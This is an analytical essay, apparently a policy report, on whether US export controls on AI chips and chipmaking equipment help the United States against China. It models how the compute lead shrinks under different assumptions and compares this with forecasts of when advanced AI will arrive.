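The gap is smaller partly because training a model takes only a small part of a country's compute. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800 hours to train its V3 model, which 10,000 of the chips could do in 12 days. ChinaTalk raised that figure by half in case DeepSeek had understated it, then added the likely needs of China's other developers. It concluded that 128,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for all their training and research, less than 5 percent of its estimate of China's total compute. Training runs have grown since V3 came out in 2024, so the figure is probably higher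 now.

China can also concentrate its best chips on a few developers. CSIS argues that this matters more than national totals, and that China already had enough chips to match a 100,000-GPU training cluster like the one xAI had built in Memphis. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips still dominate the training of China's most advanced models. American compute, meanwhile, is spread over many uses. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI labs don't use most of the world's AI compute.

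Chinese developers can also gain computing power by renting chips abroad, and Chan reports that Chinese companies have trained models this way. ChinaTalk's first study expressed doubt that Chinese developers could use foreign data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training run mainly need fast links to each other, and the developer can be far away.

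Chinese developers also spend less by following, because they can use published methods without paying for the experiments that failed. Some use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. CEPA lists distillation and smuggled chips as the main ways that Chinese firms are eroding the American lead, but both are getting harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American laboratories were cracking down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

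### What more compute still buys

A model is trained once, but every use of it takes additional compute. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times the compute, that country can serve about five times as many users or give each user more compute.

Light use of AI takes little compute. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour it estimates for business customers, the same use would need about 16,000, which is still a small part of the 237,000 it thinks China needs to run models around the clock. Businesses use much more, and one that uses a trillion tokens a year needs more compute than tens of millions of casual users.

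AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, are also heavy users. If an agent uses 5 million tokens a day, one H100 could support nearly four agents at 0.8 million tokens an hour. If all their compute went to agents, the five American companies could run about 54 million on their 14 million H100-equivalents, while China could run about 11 million on its 2.8 million.

China's demand for AI computing power is growing faster than Chinese chipmakers can meet it. ChinaTalk estimates that global token use has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese use grew that fast in 2026, China would need about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, 8 million more than it had at the start. Its own chipmakers will probably add only about 1.1 million. Better use of existing chips and more efficient models could cover part of the shortfall. Otherwise, Chinese companies will have to limit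 use, raise prices or divert chips from research.

Chip shortages hurt research because developers test many ideas on small models before training a large one. A laboratory with more compute can run more of these tests at once and try the promising ideas at a larger scale. DeepSeek again named compute as a constraint in its technical paper on its V3.2 model, released in December 2025.

The gap in compute could become a larger gap in models. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030 if training runs keep growing. At that scale, China could no longer keep up by combining smuggled chips, older Nvidia chips and Ascends in one large cluster. Algorithms that need much less compute could delay that point, and CSIS expects China to look for them. But American developers could use the same methods on many more chips.

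## Whether denial pays if advanced AI comes soon or late

Export controls give the United States a larger lead in computing power now, but may shrink it later by pushing China to make its own chips. Whether the controls help the United States overall depends on when AI starts to change national power. If that happens by the early 2030s, they probably leave the United States better off. If it takes until the 2040s, the outcome depends on how fast the lead erodes, which nobody knows with confidence.

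### The timeline argument

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a March 2025 brief by Mikołaj Barczentewicz of the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the value of the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, China will have too few chips to use it widely, even if Chinese developers build or copy the best models. If it takes ten years or more, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have cost American firms revenue and sped up a competitor's development. Barczentewicz doesn't say which timeline is more likely.

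Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and wants strict export controls. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks denying China chips creates competition in an industry the United States dominates. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has said the restrictions will help China win in the long term unless AI does something important soon.

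In the last days of the Biden administration, the newsletter Programmable Mutter similarly described the controls as a set of bets. One bet was that AI would soon be good enough to help build better AI, so that a lead of a year or two could become a lasting advantage. Without that feedback loop, any advantage would probably be smaller and fade sooner.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the government, think the answer depends on more than timing. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, they also ask how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible combinations of answers give eight worlds. The table summarises their advice on export controls for the four in which China is racing.

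| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls to the limits of enforcement | Controls may buy time, but chip controls are nearly useless if China has good chips of its own |
| AI progress reaches a plateau | Controls are still valuable for slowing China | Controls help less and could hinder the spread of American AI abroad |

In this framework, a plateau in AI progress isn't enough to justify dropping the controls. Catching up must also be easy.

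### The case that AI had stalled

In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used Sullivan and Feldman's article to defend selling Nvidia's H200 to China, a decision Sullivan had called "nuts". According to the commentary, AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with larger models bringing only modest improvements. On that view, if superintelligence was no longer close, strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

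AI progress since February has undermined that premise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collects some of the evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In the autumn, an AI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours.

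None of this proves that superintelligence is close. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But the claim that AI has stopped improving is no longer a defensible argument for looser controls.

Brookings also argued that the controls were not working well, because Chinese companies had built capable models anyway, at least one of them entirely on Chinese chips. This argument still holds, and it matters more in Sullivan and Feldman's framework, because they separate the question of how hard AI is to copy from the question of superintelligence, while Brookings treated the difficulty of copying as part of the superintelligence scenario. The evidence on copying is mixed. Chinese models are only months behind, but most leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's chips.

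### A model of the trade-off

Suppose the US lead is American computing power divided by Chinese computing power. With controls, it starts at 10 to 1 and halves every four years as China builds up its own industry. Without controls, China buys more foreign chips, so the lead starts at only 4 to 1. But China also has less reason to replace those chips, so the lead halves every eight years. These numbers are illustrative. After t years:

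- With controls, the lead is 10 × 2^(−t/4).
- Without controls, the lead is 4 × 2^(−t/8).

The leads are equal when 10/4 = 2^(t/4 − t/8), which simplifies to 2.5 = 2^(t/8). So t = 8 × log₂(2.5), or about 10.6 years. Both leads are then 4/2.5, or 1.6 to 1. Controls give the United States a larger lead before that point but leave it worse off afterward. China catches up after 13.3 years with controls and 16 years without.

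If the lead under controls halves every six years instead of four, the leads with and without controls are equal when 2.5 = 2^(t/6 − t/8) = 2^(t/24), which gives 31.7 years. By then China has caught up in both cases, after 19.9 years with controls and 16 without. The US lead is therefore larger with controls until China catches up.

A much smaller change would reverse the result. If the lead under controls halves every h years, China catches up after h × log₂(10), or about 3.3h, years. That is more than 16 years when h is above about 4.8, so in this model the case against controls holds if the lead halves every four years but not if it halves every five.

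The table changes one assumption about the lead under controls at a time and keeps the case without controls the same.

| Lead under controls | Leads cross after | Lead when they cross | China catches up under controls after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 10, halves every 4 years | 10.6 years | 1.6 to 1 | 13.3 years |
| Halves every 3 years | 6.3 years | 2.3 to 1 | 10.0 years |
| Halves every 6 years | 31.7 years | China already ahead | 19.9 years |
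| Starts at 6 | 4.7 years | 2.7 to 1 | 10.3 years |
| Starts at 20 | 18.6 years | China already ahead | 17.3 years |
| Stays at 10 for 3 years, then halves every 4 | 16.6 years | China already ahead | 16.3 years |

If the lead doesn't start to shrink for three years, having no controls loses its advantage. This matters because Huawei's output has so far been shrinking relative to Nvidia's.

### What the evidence says about the model's numbers

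Estimates of the starting US lead vary widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, and that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Adamson, Khan and colleagues put the ratio at 31 to 1 with a ban and less than 4 to 1 if Nvidia could sell the B30A, a more powerful chip than the H200, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. These ratios cover a single year's chips, so they change more with export policy than ratios for the total installed stock do.

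Smuggling also makes the starting lead under controls smaller than the rules imply. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China, according to Nanos and colleagues. Much of this gap is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made, Taiwan counts them by where it sent them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have such a high average price that many of them probably contain AI chips.

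Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) is a better comparison for the model because it estimates all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its looser scenario, those firms can rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In its tighter scenario, the US enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
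|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Tighter controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows quickly, the US lead halves about every two and a half years under both looser and tighter controls. If production grows slowly, the lead halves about every six years under looser controls and keeps growing under tighter ones. At either growth rate, tighter controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030.

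But critics think tighter controls would make Chinese production grow faster. If the controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, and it would be shrinking faster under tighter controls. Such a large effect seems unlikely, because the controls have pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers but have also kept memory and chipmaking tools from those suppliers.

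The halving time under controls is the number in the model least constrained by evidence. Estimates of the starting lead vary, but Rhodium's scenarios leave open even whether the lead will shrink by 2030. Past data can't settle this, since the lead has mostly been growing. The halving time without controls is also uncertain, because nobody can observe what China would have done with free access to Nvidia's best chips.

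### AI forecasts beside the lithography dates

Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed two people on either side of that view. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees an over 50 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

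The table compares these forecasts with the midpoints of the AI Futures Project's ranges for Chinese lithography. The leads come from the original version of the model, starting at the end of 2026.

| End of year | Forecast | Lead with controls | Lead without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI does all AI research, slightly more likely than not (Kokotajlo) | 8.4 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field (Dwarkesh Patel) | 5.0 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
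| 2035 | China makes 7 nm chips at scale on its own immersion machines | 2.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2038 | China uses its own EUV machines at scale, earlier midpoint | 1.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2040 | Full automation (Erdil's median) | 0.9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2041 | China uses its own EUV machines at scale, later midpoint | 0.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

If Kokotajlo or Dwarkesh Patel is right, AI will become decisive before China can make advanced chips in bulk with Chinese-made lithography machines. China could still expand production with the ASML machines it already has, but the controls would leave it well behind when AI becomes decisive.

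Erdil's forecast is harder to turn into a policy. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of becoming decisive at the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance of doing so in 2040. In the early case, controls make the American lead 2.1 times as large, a gain of about 1.1 doublings. In the late case, they make it about a quarter smaller, a loss of about 0.4 doublings. Controls are then worthwhile if a doubling of the lead matters at least 1.6 times as much in the early case as in the late one. That seems plausible, since the early case would probably involve very rapid progress. If the lead under controls halves every six years instead of four, controls are better in both cases.

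The lithography dates also cast doubt on the four-year halving time, which would require China to cut the American lead from 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1 by 2035, mostly with imported machines and while still struggling to make enough memory. The lead seems more likely to hold for several years and then shrink quickly. In the model, controls are the better choice if the lead holds for at least three years.

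### How soon each control takes effect

Some controls take effect much faster than others, though people making the timeline argument usually treat them as a single policy. A Chinese developer that can buy new AI chips might need 6 to 12 months to get and install them, then another 6 to 18 months to train and refine a model. A ban on those chips therefore starts to affect models after one to two years. It affects services sooner, because new chips can run an existing model as soon as they are installed.

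A ban on chipmaking equipment takes longer to have an effect, since fabs can keep using the machines they have. The Netherlands withheld EUV machines from China in 2019, but this didn't clearly hold SMIC back until about 2023. New fabs are also slow to build. TSMC took between four and five years to go from announcing its Arizona fab to producing chips there.

| Control | Approximate delay before it affects AI | Main reason |
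|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | Weeks to months | Data centres can stop serving a customer |
| Finished AI chips | 1 to 2 years | Developers must install chips and train models |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 to 3 years | Chip designers stockpile memory before the ban |
| Chipmaking equipment | 5 to 6 years | Fabs keep their old machines, and new chips take time to reach models |

The rental rule of November 2026 is already changing behaviour. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Banks have reportedly paused loans for some of these projects.

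Because of these delays, the best controls depend on when advanced AI arrives. If Congress banned sales of new chipmaking equipment to China in early 2027, the ban would probably not affect AI models until 2032 or later, too late to matter if Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is right. A ban on servicing existing machines could work sooner. If advanced AI arrives by 2030, the most important controls are limits on chip sales, renting and smuggling, along with the equipment controls that governments imposed years ago. If it arrives around 2040, new equipment controls have plenty of time to work.

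Thompson wants stricter controls on equipment and none on finished chips. In the model, chip controls mainly raise the starting lead, while equipment controls mainly slow its decline. The original policy's lead starts at 10 to 1 and halves every four years. If the lead under Thompson's policy started at 4 to 1 but halved only every 12 years, it would be the larger of the two after about eight years. But this comparison favours Thompson, since the original policy includes equipment controls too. It also assumes that selling chips would make China less eager to replace them, and Beijing's resistance to the H200 suggests otherwise.

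### Whether an early lead lasts

An early lead is worth most if AI can improve itself. Rhodium calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks the fundamental question is whether it would give the leader a decisive advantage or work more gradually. Erdil describes a fast version as perhaps ten years of progress in six months, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A country six months behind would then be ten years behind at today's pace of progress. The country with more chips could also run more experiments during those months.

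In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that if AI development keeps needing enormous resources and systems can rapidly improve themselves, middle powers such as India and Japan will never catch up. China is much closer to the frontier and may be able to copy or steal American advances. Sullivan and Feldman treat a permanent lead as an extreme case and expect China to start racing at once if the United States reaches superintelligence first.

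A large lead in chips has so far produced only a small lead in models. *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a May 2026 Anthropic paper, argued that stricter enforcement and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. More recent reports suggest that the gap may widen, though by less than that. Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a similar CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. If AI advances gradually, a nine-month lead is commercially useful but hardly decisive.

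ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the contest will be decided in a two-year window, and points out that Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025. If there is no single decisive date, the lead in every year matters. In the original model, controls increase the lead for the first 10.6 years and reduce it afterwards. If every doubling counts equally in every year, the later losses don't cancel the earlier gains until year 21. Gradual progress therefore weakens the case for controls less than a single late date would.

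Owning chips may also matter less if AI spreads gradually. The country that gains most could be the one whose factories and hospitals use AI best, and a Chinese company could rent foreign chips or pay to use an American model. A ban may also raise the price of chips in China more than it blocks sales, because scarce goods tend to go to the highest bidder. But higher prices can still reduce how many chips China gets, and Washington can withdraw access to rented chips, as it has begun to do. Chinese businesses also rely heavily on Chinese models, whose developers need chips to run them.

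The United States could use its lead to slow down and make AI safer. Amodei wants American companies to pace their development, and Rhodium explains that on this view they can do so only if China slows down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He favours an immediate pause and an international agreement, with efforts to slow China as a fallback if negotiations fail. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need such a treaty. Export controls could give safety researchers some time but make it harder to negotiate the much longer slowdown that Lifland thinks they need.

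### AI-assisted toolmaking and military aims

Powerful AI could help China build the machines it can't buy and bring the lithography dates forward by several years. In the model, that would shorten the halving time after AI arrives, so the American lead would erode faster just as it became most valuable.

The United States and its allies could use AI in the same way, and a larger stock of chips would let them run more AI engineers. They could improve chip designs and software quickly while China was still building and testing machines. AI could therefore help China replace a missing tool without helping it catch up with the frontier. This possibility is a stronger objection to relying on EUV controls in the 2040s than to limiting chip sales now.

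Controls may also have military aims that don't depend on superintelligence. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Washington wants to constrain both the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. A military could use ordinary AI to analyse intelligence or steer drones, so denying it chips could be useful even if AI improved little from here. Limits on a country's total compute would do little to stop a weapons laboratory, which needs few chips, but would do more to restrict military uses that need millions of chips running constantly.

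### Lost sales and Taiwan

Critics also worry that controls weaken the companies that created the American lead. ITIF (2025), the think tank that Castro heads, pointed to the $5.5 billion loss Nvidia reported after Washington restricted its sales to China in spring 2025. It argued that the American market alone is too small to pay for the next generation of chips.

Lost sales to China matter less while chips are scarce. Adamson and colleagues note that if demand exceeds manufacturing capacity, selling more chips to China means selling fewer to everyone else. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China. If the memory in those chips could have gone into chips for American buyers, Nvidia would lose little revenue by not making them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study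 of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the controls.

The objection would be stronger if AI progress slowed and demand for chips fell. Nvidia would then have chips to spare, and Chinese orders could help pay for research. So lost sales are likely to do the most damage in the scenario Brookings described, where the strategic case for denial is also weaker.

Denial could also become more burdensome the longer it lasts. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington can exploit chokepoints in computing only by extending controls over more and more of the digital economy. Controls have spread from chips to memory, servicing and rented data centres, which supports his argument, and a policy that has to last until 2040 would probably need many more such extensions.

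The most serious harm from export controls could be a war over Taiwan. China and the United States both rely on TSMC, and a war would probably destroy or disrupt its fabs, which gives China a reason to avoid one. ICLE warns that controls could weaken this deterrent. China has less to lose from a war if it can't buy TSMC's best chips, and less still if it learns to make its own, while the United States would remain dependent on Taiwan. It is unclear how much chips affect Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, but the danger would grow as China became more self-sufficient, unless the United States had already moved enough chipmaking elsewhere.
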